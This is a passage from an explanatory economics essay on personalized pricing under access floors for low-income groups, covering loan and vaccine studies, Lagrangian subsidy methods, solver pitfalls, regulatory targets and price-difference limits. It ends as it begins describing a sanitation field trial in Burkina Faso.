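Kallus and Zhou used data from this experiment to estimate personalized interest rates. Compared with a constant rate of about 7.2% a month, the personalized rates increased access for women and low-income borrowers, but with a loss for other borrowers. Kallus and Zhou set no access floor, so the shift was a by-product of the optimization.

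The gains were probably small in absolute terms. By Karlan and Zinman's estimates, cutting every woman's rate from 7.2% to 3.25%, the lowest the lender tried, would have raised the share of women applying by about 1.4 points, from a base of about 9%. Personalized rates would have raised it by less if most women's rates were above 3.25%.

The baseline, a constant rate of 7.2%, is below even the lender's standard rate for its safest clients, and most clients normally paid 11.75%. Karlan and Zinman found that cuts below the standard rates lost money, so a profit-seeking lender probably wouldn't have offered everyone 7.2%. The comparison is therefore useful for seeing who gains relative to whom when rates become personal, but much less useful for judging whether women would have had better access than they did under the lender's actual prices.

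### Prices for a vaccine

Randomized loan prices are scarce, and Kallus and Zhou's other case is a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a viral infection of the central nervous system. Sweden recommends the vaccine to people who spend time outdoors in risk areas but doesn't include it in the national vaccination program. At the time of the study, three doses cost about 1,050 kronor, or 105 euros. A vaccine seller doesn't face defaults or need to turn applicants down, so access depends on the price and on whether people want the vaccine.

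The data came from Slunge's online survey of a panel of Swedish adults in October 2013, reported in *The Willingness to Pay for Vaccination against Tick-Borne Encephalitis* (2015). Slunge asked each unvaccinated respondent whether they would get vaccinated, or have someone in their household vaccinated, if the three doses cost a certain amount, chosen at random from 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 kronor. Slunge's demand model uses 1,151 answers, but Kallus and Zhou report 1,116.

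Their estimates for three ways of pricing the vaccine were:

| Pricing | Low-income take-up | Revenue (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 24.2% | 313.6 |
| Group prices | 26.7% | 282.2 |
| Personalized prices | 27.5% | 318.8 |

Compared with a uniform price, personalized prices raised low-income take-up by 3.3 percentage points and revenue by 1.7%. Supporters of personalized pricing hope for this combination.

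The revenue from group prices is surprisingly low, though. A seller setting group prices could charge every group the same price, so under a single demand model the best group prices must earn at least as much as the best uniform price. The group prices here earned 10% less. Kallus and Zhou may have chosen the group prices with one demand model and calculated revenue with another, or chosen them on one part of the sample and tested them on the rest. They may also have chosen them with a goal other than revenue in mind. The three totals are compatible with any of these explanations.

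Unless the revenue shortfall is explained, the 26.7% isn't good evidence for group pricing, because a seller willing to give up a tenth of its revenue could also raise low-income take-up by cutting the price for everybody. If the shortfall is due to estimation error, the other rows are in doubt too, because 31.4 thousand kronor is six times the 5.2 thousand that personalized prices appear to add.

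A second weakness is that nobody in the survey paid anything. In areas with a risk of infection, 35% of the unvaccinated said they would get the vaccine at 1,000 kronor, only 50 kronor below the market price at which none of them had yet bought it. Some were surely sincere, since a quarter of the unvaccinated in these areas told Slunge that they meant to get vaccinated but hadn't got around to it. A seller that relied on these answers could still overestimate demand and promise more access than it would achieve.

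The gain in access is also small next to what a subsidy might do. Slunge estimates that making the vaccine free would raise the vaccination rate among low-income households in risk areas from 15% to about 68%. A seller looking for revenue would not give the vaccine away unprompted. Kallus and Zhou's comparison doesn't include fairness constraints, but Elmachtoub and colleagues later added them to the pricing of the same vaccine.

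### When poorer customers are less price-sensitive

Poorer people appear to be willing to pay less for the vaccine, as is commonly assumed. In Slunge's model, the chance of buying at a given price rises by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra 1,000 kronor of monthly household income. Demand for loans is harder to predict, because the shortage of money that makes a high rate painful is often also the reason people borrow.

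Some evidence from lending does support the assumption. Karlan and Zinman cite a study of a nonprofit lender in Bangladesh by Rajeev Dehejia, Heather Montgomery and Jonathan Morduch, who found that poorer borrowers were about three times as responsive to interest rates as better-off ones. The study used a change in the lender's pricing policy rather than random offers, so other things may have changed at the same time. The difference is still far bigger than in the South African experiment.

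Other evidence, however, suggests that borrowers who are short of cash pay more attention to the monthly payment than to the rate. At 7.75% a month, a loan of 1,000 rand over four months costs 328 rand a month. Over twelve months, the same payment at the same rate would cover a loan of 2,036 rand. The borrower pays far more interest in total but gets about twice as much money now.

Karlan and Zinman tested this by printing an example loan in some of the letters, with its length set at random to four, six or twelve months. Clients who saw a longer example tended to choose a longer loan, so they could estimate how loan length affected the amount borrowed. Among 493 borrowers, each additional month raised that amount by about 16%, as much as cutting the monthly rate by 4.4 percentage points would have. When Karlan and Zinman split the borrowers by income, the effect was statistically significant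 only for the poorer ones. They report a similar pattern in a study of American car loans by Orazio Attanasio, Pinelopi Goldberg and Ekaterini Kyriazidou, where borrowers responded to the length of the loan but not detectably to the interest rate.

These results concern how much people borrow, not whether they borrow at all, which is what an access floor targets. The example loans had no detectable effect on how many clients took a loan. But the results fit the view of Gillis and Phillips that poorer or riskier borrowers can be less sensitive to price. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general rule in either direction. Whether they are less sensitive seems to depend on the product and on how else they could get money.

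Personalized pricing can work against poorer applicants, as swapping the labels on the two demand curves showed. It can also do so when they start with less access. Suppose low-income take-up is 0.6 - 0.025p, while higher-income take-up is still 1 - 0.05p. Fewer low-income applicants want a loan at any realistic price, but each extra dollar of margin deters only half as many. Average take-up is 0.8 - 0.0375p, so the best uniform price is 0.8 / 0.075, or 10.67.

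| | Low-income price | Higher-income price | Low-income access | Higher-income access | Revenue per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 10.67 | 10.67 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 4.27 |
| Separate group prices | 12 | 10 | 30% | 50% | 4.30 |

The group that already had less access loses some of it and pays more, while the better-off group gets a discount. The lender gains less than 1% in revenue. It could avoid harming low-income applicants by adding a floor that keeps their access at 33.3%. It would then charge them 10.67 and everyone else 10, and give up about 0.02 per applicant, or half a percent of its revenue. But a lender that had assumed its poorer applicants were more price-sensitive would have seen no need for the floor.

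## Solving for prices under an access floor

Once a lender has estimated how take-up responds to price, it can work out which prices meet an access floor at the lowest cost. With one price per group, this takes a few lines of algebra. Setting a separate price for each of 100,000 applicants seems much harder, because the floor applies to the group's average take-up, which depends on every member's price. A standard technique avoids this difficulty by replacing the floor with an imaginary subsidy on each loan to the group. The technique is simplest when the lender may use group membership to set prices, which the law doesn't always allow.

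### A floor works like a subsidy

Let D(p) be the estimated chance that a particular applicant takes the loan at margin p. It can depend on anything the lender knows about her. The lender chooses a price for each applicant to

maximize the average of p × D(p) over all applicants, subject to: the average of D(p) over the protected group ≥ f,

where f is the floor. The technique moves the floor into the quantity that the lender maximizes. The lender picks a number λ, zero or higher, and maximizes the Lagrangian:

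average revenue + λ × (the group's access - f).

Suppose the group makes up a share ρ of all applicants. The group's access is an average over fewer people than average revenue is, so each member's take-up gets a weight of λ/ρ when the lender averages over everybody. Apart from λf, which no price affects, the Lagrangian is then the average over all applicants of

- (p + λ/ρ) × D(p) for each member of the group
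- p × D(p) for everyone else.

No term contains two people's prices, so the lender can set each price separately. Kallus and Zhou split the problem the same way. For each member of the group, the lender picks the price that would be best if it received an extra s = λ/ρ for every loan. Everyone else gets the unconstrained price.

In the running example, the lender maximizes (p + s) × (0.8 - 0.1p) for each low-income applicant. The derivative with respect to p is 0.8 - 0.2p - 0.1s, so the best price is p = 4 - s/2. Access at that price is 40% plus 5 percentage points for each dollar of subsidy, so a 50% floor requires a subsidy of $2.

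| Floor | Subsidy per loan | Low-income price | Revenue per applicant | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or lower | 0 | 4 | 3.30 | none |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 1.5% |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 3.10 | 6.1% |
| 70% | 6 | 1 | 2.85 | 13.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 0 | 2.50 | 24.2% |

The higher-income price stays at 10 throughout.

This subsidy measures what the lender gives up on the last loan it makes to reach the floor, and nobody pays it. At a price of 3, 50 of every 100 low-income applicants borrow. To attract one more borrower, the lender has to cut the price by 0.10 for everyone in the group. It collects 2.90 from the new borrower and loses 0.10 on each of the other 50, a net loss of about 2.

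λ is the floor's shadow price, the rate at which the lender's revenue per applicant falls as the floor rises. Here λ is half of s, because half of all applicants have low incomes. At a floor of 50%, λ is 1, so raising the floor by one percentage point reduces revenue by about 0.01 per applicant.

A real subsidy would produce the same price at much greater expense. If a government paid the lender 2 for every low-income loan, the lender would choose a price of 3 without being required to. For every 100 low-income applicants, the lender would make 50 loans and receive 100 from the government. It would lose only 10 by cutting its price, so it would keep the other 90 as extra profit. Most of the subsidy would go to loans the lender would have made anyway.

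### Finding the right subsidy

With many different applicants there is usually no formula for s, but the lender can find it by bisection, which means repeatedly halving a range that contains the answer:

1. Compute the group's access at the unconstrained prices. If it meets the floor, stop.
2. Find a subsidy large enough to push access above the floor. The answer lies between zero and this number.
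3. Try the midpoint. Find the best price for each member of the group at that subsidy, and average their predicted take-up.
4. If access is too low, discard the lower half of the range. Otherwise, discard the upper half.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then use its upper end, so that predicted access doesn't fall short.

For a floor of 50% and a starting range of 0 to 10, the first five guesses in the running example are:

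| Subsidy tried | Low-income price | Access | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 65.0% | lower |
| 2.5 | 2.75 | 52.5% | lower |
| 1.25 | 3.38 | 46.3% | higher |
| 1.88 | 3.06 | 49.4% | higher |
| 2.19 | 2.91 | 50.9% | lower |

Twenty guesses narrow the range by a factor of about a million.

Bisection relies on access never falling when the subsidy rises, and this holds for any demand curve. Let R₁ and A₁ be the revenue per group member and the access that result from the best prices at a subsidy of s₁, and R₂ and A₂ the same at a higher subsidy s₂. Each set of prices is the best for its own subsidy, so

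R₁ + s₁A₁ ≥ R₂ + s₁A₂ and R₂ + s₂A₂ ≥ R₁ + s₂A₁.

Adding the two and canceling gives (s₂ - s₁)(A₂ - A₁) ≥ 0, so A₂ can't be below A₁.

If the search ends with access exactly at the floor, the lender also knows that no other prices meeting the floor could earn more revenue. Such prices would bring in at least as much subsidy, so if they earned more revenue, the lender would have chosen them when it maximized revenue plus subsidy.

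The work in each round is light. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that fairness constraints at the pricing stage may become a computational burden when there is one price to choose for every customer. Here, once the lender has fixed the subsidy, it can price each customer without looking at the others. For some demand models it doesn't even need to search. Suppose take-up is logistic, an S-shaped curve that lenders often fit to yes-or-no data:

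D(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(kp - u)),

where u is higher for applicants who want the loan more and k measures price sensitivity. Elmachtoub and colleagues give a formula for the best price in terms of the seller's cost. A subsidy works like a lower cost, so the formula becomes

p = (1 + W(e^(u + ks - 1))) / k - s,

where W(z) is the number w for which w × e^w = z. Standard software computes it.

### Why the first points of access are cheap

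In the table of floors, raising access from 40% to 50% costs 0.05 per applicant, and going on to 60% costs another 0.15. The pattern holds for any straight-line demand curve a - bp. To reach access A, the lender must charge (a - A)/b, so its revenue per group member is

A(a - A)/b = a²/(4b) - (A - a/2)²/b.

The first term is the most the lender can earn, and a/2 is access at the unconstrained price. Raising access by δ above a/2 therefore costs the lender δ²/b per member of the group, or ρδ²/b per applicant, so doubling the added access quadruples the loss.

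A floor for every individual can become expensive even faster, because raising it affects more people. Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated 1,000 customers with linear demand and raised such a floor in five equal steps. The profit losses were 0.04%, 0.3%, 1.0%, 2.3% and 4.0%. Under a pure square rule, losses that ended at 4.0% would have started at about 0.16%.

Small increases in access are also cheap when demand isn't linear, as long as revenue changes smoothly with price, because it is then nearly flat around its peak. Let d be the rate at which take-up falls as the price rises, and let c be the curvature of revenue, the rate at which its slope falls. With a subsidy of s, the best price is the one at which

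slope of revenue = s × d.

A small price cut raises the slope of revenue from zero to about c times the cut. Therefore:

- price cut ≈ s × d / c
- access gained, δ ≈ d × price cut
- revenue lost per group member ≈ c × (price cut)² / 2 = c × δ² / (2d²).

In the running example, d is 0.1 and c is 0.2, so the price falls by half of the subsidy, as before. Kallus and Zhou give a formula for the same price response, but the curvature in the printed version should be that of the logarithm of revenue. They also say at one point that customers buy when their valuation is below the price, but it should be above.

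For a given value of d, a flatter revenue curve (a smaller c) means the seller loses less revenue by providing access. In the vaccine data, Kallus and Zhou found that revenue from the low-income group was flatter around its peak than revenue from the high-income group. They concluded that a seller could raise low-income take-up substantially without much extra cost.

Price cuts lose little revenue when the revenue curve is flat, but if take-up hardly responds to price, the lender needs a large cut to gain much access. The less price-sensitive low-income group from the discussion of demand, with take-up of 0.6 - 0.025p, has a revenue curve a quarter as curved as the original group's. Yet ten more points of access cost 0.40 per member of that group, compared with 0.10 in the original group, because the lender has to cut the price by 4 instead of 1. A lender should therefore compare groups by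 the cost of access, c/d².

### When a solver stops at the wrong price

Pricing software often adjusts prices in whichever direction improves the result and stops when no small change helps. This method finds the best prices if the problem is concave, which roughly means that the objective has a single peak and the constraints don't split the allowed choices into separate pieces. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, proves that for concave problems some value of λ leads to the constrained optimum.

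Whether the problem is concave can depend on which variable the lender chooses. If it chooses each applicant's take-up and works back to the price, the floor becomes a simple minimum on average take-up. With linear demand, revenue as a function of take-up A is A(a - A)/b, which is concave. With logistic demand, revenue is not generally concave in price, but Pham and Mai (2026), in *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit*, cite earlier proofs that it is concave in the probability of purchase for a single type of customer.

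Kallus and Zhou reach a similar result by splitting the problem by customer and then taking logarithms. They assume that the density of valuations is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. Normal, exponential and logistic distributions satisfy this assumption. For each customer, log(p + s) + log D(p) then has a single peak.

When different kinds of customer share a price, revenue can have more than one peak. In the running example, revenue under a uniform price peaks at 2.70 when the price is 6, falls to 2.40 at 8, and rises to a second peak of 2.50 at 10. A solver that starts at 9 and moves toward higher revenue will stop at 10, where no low-income applicant borrows. Separate group prices remove the second peak, but a solver can still get stuck if it starts at a bad point because, as Elmachtoub and colleagues note, cutting demand off at zero makes profit non-concave.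 Revenue from low-income applicants is zero at every price above 8, so if the solver starts at 9, a small price change in either direction does not change that revenue.

Smooth demand models have the same weakness once they combine different customers. *Optimal Pricing under Mixed Logit Choice* (2016) gives an example with one product and widely varying tastes, where the logarithm of revenue is 0.626 at a price of 3.75, below the average of its values at 3.25 and 4.25, which is 0.638. Revenue is therefore not log-concave, since that would require the middle value to be at least the average. Pham and Mai plot revenue from one product sold at one price to two, three and four types of customer, and find more peaks as the number of types grows.

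These errors can be expensive. Zhu, He and Tawarmalani (2026), in *Optimal Pricing under Logit-Based Choice Model*, simulated 100 markets in which 20 types of customer faced the same prices for 20 products. In 51 of the markets, the best possible prices earned more than twice as much as the prices found by a local search. Rounding may explain some of the difference, because the local search ignored the five prices allowed for each product and then moved each of its prices to the nearest allowed one. Zhu and colleagues also proved that finding the best shared prices is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every large case quickly. When each type has its own prices, the problem splits into a separate one for each type and becomes easy to solve exactly.

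A lender with one loan product is closer to the easy case. It may charge everyone in a risk band the same rate, and revenue from the band may have several peaks, but for a given subsidy it can price each band separately by trying every rate on its list. With 400 possible rates and ten bands, each round of bisection takes 4,000 calculations, which a computer does almost instantly.

When prices must come from a fixed list, there may be no subsidy that meets the access floor exactly. Suppose the lender in the running example may charge only whole dollars and must reach 45% access in the low-income group. Its best price for that group is $4 if the subsidy is below $1 and $3 if it is slightly above $1, so access jumps from 40% to 50%. The lender can charge the whole group $3 and exceed the floor, or meet it exactly by charging a random half $3 and the rest $4. With thousands of varied applicants,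 the jumps happen at different subsidies and mostly average out.

### Floors that no price can meet

Some floors are impossible to meet. In the running example, only 80% of low-income applicants would borrow at a margin of zero, so no floor above 80% is feasible unless the lender accepts a loss on each of those loans. If the floor is infeasible, bisection will not find a solution. A lender can check feasibility beforehand by computing access with every group member's price set to the lowest it will allow.

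The lender can raise low-income access further if it can cover losses on one group with profits from the other. At a margin of -2, every low-income applicant borrows. The lender loses 2.00 on each but earns 5.00 per higher-income applicant, so it makes 1.50 per applicant overall. A 90% floor is therefore feasible only if the lender has to break even in total rather than on each loan.

Kallus and Zhou's general version of the problem includes a break-even condition on the total, which becomes restrictive once the lender has overheads. Suppose these come to 3.00 per applicant. Higher-income applicants bring in 5.00 each, so low-income applicants must bring in at least 1.00 each. The lowest price that achieves this is about 1.55, at which 64.5% of them borrow. The lender can therefore meet a floor of 60% but not 70%, even though its margin before overheads would still be positive at 70%.

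A regulator that imposes a floor needs a rule for cases where a firm can't meet it. The US Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) sets targets for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Under FHFA's *2026-2028 Enterprise Housing Goals* (2025), a company that misses a target faces no further action for that year if FHFA decides that the target wasn't feasible. FHFA can also lower a target at a company's request if market conditions or the company's finances require it. Such exceptions seem unavoidable, but they give a firm a reason to claim that it can't meet a floor that is merely expensive.

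### Who gets the extra loans

A floor on a group's average access amounts to the same subsidy, s, for every loan to the group. With linear demand, every member's price falls by s/2, and her chance of borrowing rises by b × s/2, where b is her price sensitivity. The most price-sensitive members therefore gain the most access, and they may not be the poorest.

Suppose take-up is 0.6 - 0.05p in the poorer half of the low-income group and 1 - 0.15p in the other half. The average is still 0.8 - 0.1p. The poorer half is less price-sensitive here, as Gillis and Phillips suggest poorer or riskier borrowers often are. If the lender can price the two halves separately, its options include:

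| Floors | Price, poorer half | Price, other half | Access, poorer half | Access, other half | Revenue lost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.33 | 30% | 50% | none |
| 50% for the group | 5 | 2.33 | 35% | 65% | 0.05 |
| 50% for the group and 40% for the poorer half | 4 | 2.67 | 40% | 60% | 0.07 |
| 50% for each half | 2 | 3.33 | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

With only the group floor, the better-off half gains 15 points of access and the poorer half gains 5. The lender meets its promise to the group, but the gap within the group widens from 20 points to 30. If the poorer half had been more price-sensitive, it would have gained more instead. A lender can't know which half will gain more without estimating demand within the group.

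As with the city and the countryside earlier, a separate floor for each half protects the members who would gain least, but it costs more. Here it costs four times as much as guaranteeing 50% on average, for the same total number of low-income loans. A compromise, which keeps the group floor and adds a 40% floor for the poorer half, costs only a third more than the group floor alone. The calculation hardly changes, because each floor adds its own subsidy. In the compromise, every low-income loan gets an imaginary subsidy of 1.33, and loans to the poorer half get another 2.67.

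The lender could also skip the optimization and cut every low-income margin by 25%. That would also bring average access to 50%, with 37.5% in the poorer half, and would cost 0.054 per applicant instead of 0.050. Pham and Mai warn that adjusting unconstrained prices afterwards to satisfy a constraint can lose substantial revenue, but in this example the extra loss is tiny and the poorer half does slightly better.

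FHFA's targets use the nested design. For 2026 to 2028, at least 21% of the home-purchase mortgages that each company buys should be to borrowers with at most 80% of their area's median income, and at least 3.5% to borrowers with at most 50%. A company can also pass by matching the actual share in the market. The previous targets were 25% and 6%, so the second fell by more in relative terms. If a company just met both targets, one in six of the low-income mortgages it bought would now be to borrowers within the 50% limit, down from about one in four.

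These targets set a minimum share of the company's loans, whereas an access floor sets a minimum share of the group's applicants. A company can raise the group's share of its loans by making fewer loans to everyone else, a tactic known as "denominator management". FHFA, in its *Significant Regulatory Action Determination, Major Rule Assessment and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025), raised the concern that aggressive targets lead lenders to turn away middle-class borrowers or charge them more.

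The running example supports that concern. Without any requirement, 44% of the lender's loans go to low-income applicants. If a regulator requires 50%, which amounts to access parity because the groups are the same size, the lender raises the higher-income price from 10 to 10.67. The rule acts like a subsidy on each loan to a low-income applicant and a tax on each loan to a higher-income applicant.

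## What access constraints cost in tests

In the running example, raising low-income access from 40% to 50% costs the lender 1.5% of its revenue. But the example's demand curves are invented, and the lender knows them exactly. Most tests on actual data are simulations, in which a computer predicts who would buy. In the main field trial, real households faced personalized prices meant to widen access, but for sanitation, not loans.

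### Two places to put a constraint

A firm first estimates demand and then chooses prices. The access floors discussed so far apply at the second step. Elmachtoub and colleagues compared this with applying the requirement at the first step, where the analyst picks the demand model that fits the data best among those whose most profitable prices would meet the requirement. The pricing software then maximizes profit without a constraint, but it uses a demand model that the analyst has distorted to meet the requirement.

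Applying the access constraint when fitting the demand model suits a firm that can't alter its pricing software, or whose sales staff care only about profit. If the firm applies the constraint when optimizing prices instead, it keeps an undistorted estimate of demand and can tighten or loosen the requirement without refitting the model.

The choice also affects customers. Suppose the lender in the running example charged both groups similar prices in the past and knows how many applicants would borrow at a margin of zero. It starts from prices of 4 and 10 and must narrow either the price gap or the access gap.

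| Requirement | Where it enters | Low-income price | Higher-income price | Low-income access | Higher-income access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price gap cut from 6 to 5 | Optimization | 4.33 | 9.33 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Price gap cut from 6 to 5 | Estimation | 4.05 | 9.05 | 39.5% | 54.7% |
| Access gap cut from 10 points to 5 | Optimization | 3.67 | 10.33 | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| Access gap cut from 10 points to 5 | Estimation | 3.95 | 10.89 | 40.5% | 45.5% |

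Both groups do better if a constraint on the price gap is applied in the estimation, while a constraint on the access gap is better for both if it is applied in the optimization.

A small error in a group's estimated price sensitivity moves its price much more if the group isn't very sensitive. Changing the estimate by 0.005 moves the higher-income price by about 1 and the low-income price by only 0.2. An analyst who wants to disturb the fit as little as possible will therefore make nearly all the changes to the higher-income group's estimate. Narrowing the price gap this way lowers that group's price, which is good for buyers, but narrowing the access gap raises it. Low-income applicants then gain only half a point of access, so the access gap narrows almost entirely through leveling down, with higher-income applicants losing access.

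Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that small parity requirements have this pattern when the two groups are equally large markets and faced similar prices in the data. (They measure access as a share of those who would buy at a price of zero, while the table uses all applicants.) The ranking can reverse if the less price-sensitive group faced much higher prices, because those observations pin down its demand more firmly. In the example, its past prices would have to be about 3.5 times the other group's.

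Under a price cap or an access floor, the two methods give identical prices as long as each group has a single price. Only the prices that break the rule change, and only by enough to comply. Elmachtoub and colleagues also found that such a rule can raise profit if the seller has underestimated a group's price sensitivity and so charges it too much. In their example, the best price is 2 but the seller charges about 2.16 because of its estimate, so a mild access floor lowers the price toward 2. A lender can't count on this, since it doesn't know which way its estimates are wrong.

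### A test on vaccine prices

Elmachtoub and colleagues then used the Swedish vaccine survey to test personalized prices. They split 1,151 unvaccinated respondents into two groups, with incomes above and below 20,000 kronor. They assumed that the vaccine cost the seller 50 kronor and allowed prices of up to 2,000 kronor, twice the highest price in the survey. They fitted demand on 80% of the respondents and measured the results on the rest, about 230 people.

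Each survey respondent answered about only one price, so the survey can't show what she would have done at another. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore replaced the answers with ones generated from a fitted logistic demand curve. The respondents' incomes and attitudes are real, but their purchases are simulated, and the seller's model is guaranteed to have the correct functional form.

The table gives results with each requirement at full strictness, as percentages of the unconstrained results.

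| Requirement | Profit, in optimization | Consumer surplus, in optimization | Profit, in estimation | Consumer surplus, in estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price parity | just under 100% | just under 100% | 99.3% | 106.9% |
| Access parity | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 111.3% |
| Price cap | 94.8% | 132.5% | 87.5% | 155.8% |
| Minimum access | 99.1% | 104.3% | 56.6% | 213.2% |

The price cap is the lowest price that anyone in the fitting sample would have paid without a rule. The minimum-access rule requires each person's estimated chance of buying to be at least as high as the least willing person's would be at a price equal to cost.

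When the constraint was built into the price optimization, access parity cost the seller 0.4% of its profit and left buyers as a whole slightly worse off, as the theory of leveling down predicts. The minimum-access rule cost 0.9% of profit and raised buyers' surplus by 4.3%. The published percentages imply that unconstrained surplus was about four fifths of profit, so buyers gained nearly 4 kronor for each krona the seller gave up. As in the running example, the first steps toward full strictness cost the least. The first fifth cost 0.01% of profit, and the last fifth cost almost 0.5%.

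This is encouraging, but the 0.9% figure is for a different rule from the access floor a lender would probably want. The tested rule protects individuals of any income, rather than the average for a protected group. It also sets a fairly low bar, since it requires only that each person be at least as likely to buy as the most reluctant person would be at a price equal to cost. The published tables cover profit, surplus and welfare but not low-income take-up, so they don't show the cost of each extra low-income buyer.

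### Why the same rule cost 1% or 43%

Imposing the minimum-access rule on the demand estimation cost the seller 43% of its profit. The seller had to find a demand model that made it profitable to cut prices for the few people whose chance of buying was too low, and then used that model to set everyone's prices. With the rule imposed on the price optimization instead, the seller could cut prices for those few people and leave everyone else's unchanged.

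This was so expensive because the fitted model has a single price sensitivity, k, for all customers. Under logistic demand, the best price always exceeds cost by more than 1/k. At full strictness, the least willing person's price has to fall to about cost, which requires a very large k. The model then treats everyone as far more price-sensitive than the data suggest. Prices fell for all customers and consumer surplus more than doubled, mostly through discounts that the rule didn't require.

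A regulator might still like that outcome, but there are more direct ways to get it. The price cap in the optimization raised surplus by a third and reduced profit by 5.2%. The minimum-access rule in the estimation had a similar effect at a fifth of its full strictness, raising surplus by 29.6% and reducing profit by 3.8%. Comparing the two methods at the same strictness is therefore slightly biased against estimation, because the seller gives up very different amounts of profit.

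Imposing access parity in the estimation was costly, and its effects were erratic. At 40% of full strictness, profit fell by 11% and surplus by 43%. At full strictness, surplus was 11% higher than with no rule. A firm that tightened the requirement gradually could therefore leave both itself and its customers worse off along the way. To guarantee access, it seems safer to put the constraint in the optimization, at least when the demand model is roughly right.

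### Equal accuracy can make prices worse

If a pricing team tries to make prices fairer by requiring its demand model to be equally accurate for every group, a common rule in machine learning, it will level accuracy down. Ordinary fitting already makes the error for each group as small as it can, so the team can equalize the errors only by making the model less accurate for the group it fits better.

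Either overestimating or underestimating that group's price sensitivity can satisfy the rule. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that standard optimization software will return one or the other depending on its internal settings, regardless of the effect on prices.

Overestimating and underestimating price sensitivity by the same amount don't cancel out on average. Suppose the lender in the running example has to misstate the higher-income group's sensitivity of 0.05 by 0.01. If it uses 0.06, the price is 8.33 and access is 58.3%. If it uses 0.04, the price is 12.50 and access is 37.5%. If the two errors are equally likely, average access falls from 50% to 47.9%, and average surplus falls from 2.50 to 2.40 per applicant. The lender earns less with either error.

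In the vaccine test, requiring fully equal errors reduced profit by 0.4% and consumer surplus by 8.1%. In three other tests with different combinations of fitted and true demand, the effect on consumer surplus ranged from a 12% fall to a 1% rise. The rule has no reliable connection to what customers pay, so it is a poor substitute for a guarantee about prices or access.

### When the demand model has the wrong shape

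The vaccine results above assume that the seller has chosen the right kind of demand curve. Elmachtoub and colleagues also simulated customers whose demand was linear while the seller still fitted a logistic curve. This is closer to a lender's position, since a lender doesn't know which formula its applicants' demand follows.

Under full access parity, the true gap in access between the two income groups was wider than with no rule, whether the constraint was in the estimation or the optimization. The seller could control only the gap that its model predicted.

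The minimum-access rule failed in a different way. The lowest true chance of buying rose only slightly, and at some levels of strictness it fell. The highest chances rose substantially, which suggests that the seller was giving discounts to the wrong people. With the constraint in the optimization, the full rule cost 9.5% of profit and raised consumer surplus by 28%, so it would have looked successful if judged by surplus alone.

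A price cap still worked, because the seller sets prices directly and can tell whether it has complied without a demand model. The minimum-access rule also worked when the true and fitted demand curves were both straight lines. In that case, a 50% floor raised the lowest true chance of buying and reduced profit by only 0.3%, although a seller facing linear demand would have left most people near 50% anyway.

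These simulations cover one product, and the mismatch between the curves may be larger or smaller than it would be for a real lender. But they are direct evidence that prices can meet an access constraint in the model without meeting it among the customers.

### Limits on how far prices may differ

A regulator that distrusts demand models could restrict prices instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, studied two such limits. One caps the difference between the highest and lowest prices a seller charges, and the other caps their ratio, with both prices measured net of cost.

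The seller in the model has no competitors and knows the most each customer would pay. Without a rule, it charges each customer that amount, so everyone who values the product above its cost buys it, but no customer gets any surplus. With a rule, the seller chooses a lowest and a highest price. It still charges customers the most they would pay if that amount falls within the range. Customers who would pay more are charged the highest price, and those who would pay less than the lowest price don't buy.

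The higher-income group in the running example shows the effect. Its members' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 20, measured as margins.

| Rule | Lowest price | Highest price | Access | Profit per applicant | Surplus per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Difference of at most 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 8.75 | 0.63 |
| Ratio of at most 1.73 | 8.66 | 15 | 57% | 7.50 | 0.63 |
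| Uniform price | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 2.50 |

If prices may differ by at most 10, the lender would have to cut its highest price from 15 to 13 to serve someone who would pay only 3. It earns more by turning her away. As the limit tightens, the people willing to pay the most are charged less, and more of the people willing to pay the least get no loan.

Xu and colleagues proved that both limits work this way for several common types of demand. They also proved that, for the same consumer surplus, a limit on the difference leaves more profit than a limit on the ratio and at least as much total surplus. In their model total surplus depends only on who gets served, so the difference limit is also at least as good for access. In the table, 75% of applicants are served under the difference limit and 57% under the ratio limit.

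They checked the results on demand curves fitted to four datasets, including the Swedish vaccine survey and 208,085 applications to a major American online auto lender. For the loans, they defined the price as the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent, and estimated demand from the loan amount, credit score, prime rate and a competitor's rate. On both of these datasets, tighter limits raised consumer surplus and lowered profit and total surplus, which in this model means fewer sales. They plotted the results but gave no numbers for access. Their description of the plots puts the ratio limit ahead, which contradicts their proof and simulations. But they also say that the results match the theory, so the description may be a mistake.

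Xu and colleagues fitted a demand curve to real loan applications and calculated how a monopolist with perfect information would set prices, rather than experimenting with loan offers. Assuming perfect information probably exaggerates the loss of access, because such a seller serves everyone before the limit is imposed and a real lender doesn't. The calculation also doesn't include a protected group. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of claims that limiting price differences widens access.

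### The search for evidence from loan offers

*Personalized dynamic pricing strategies with fairness in the credit market* (Liu, Wu and Bi, 2026) tested software that sorts customers into clusters, tries out rates on each, and learns from their responses which rates to charge. Adding a fairness rule to the clustering slightly reduced revenue, though the software still earned more than the prices in the dataset. This small loss provides little evidence about the cost of an access floor, because the data come from a virtual Irish bank and the rule concerns customers' perceptions of fairness rather than a protected group's level of access.

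None of these studies tested an access floor on real loan offers. Karlan and Zinman's experiment used real offers, but it set rates at random and had no floor. Lenders may have run such tests without publishing them, but public evidence on how people respond to prices designed to widen access has to come from other products.

### A field trial in Burkina Faso

*Pricing People into the Market* (Johnson and Lipscomb, 2019) reports a randomized trial in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Households there have to empty their latrine pits at least every few years. They can hire a vacuum truck or have the pit emptied by hand, which usually leaves the sludge in the street. Many who use the manual service say they would prefer a truck but can't afford one.

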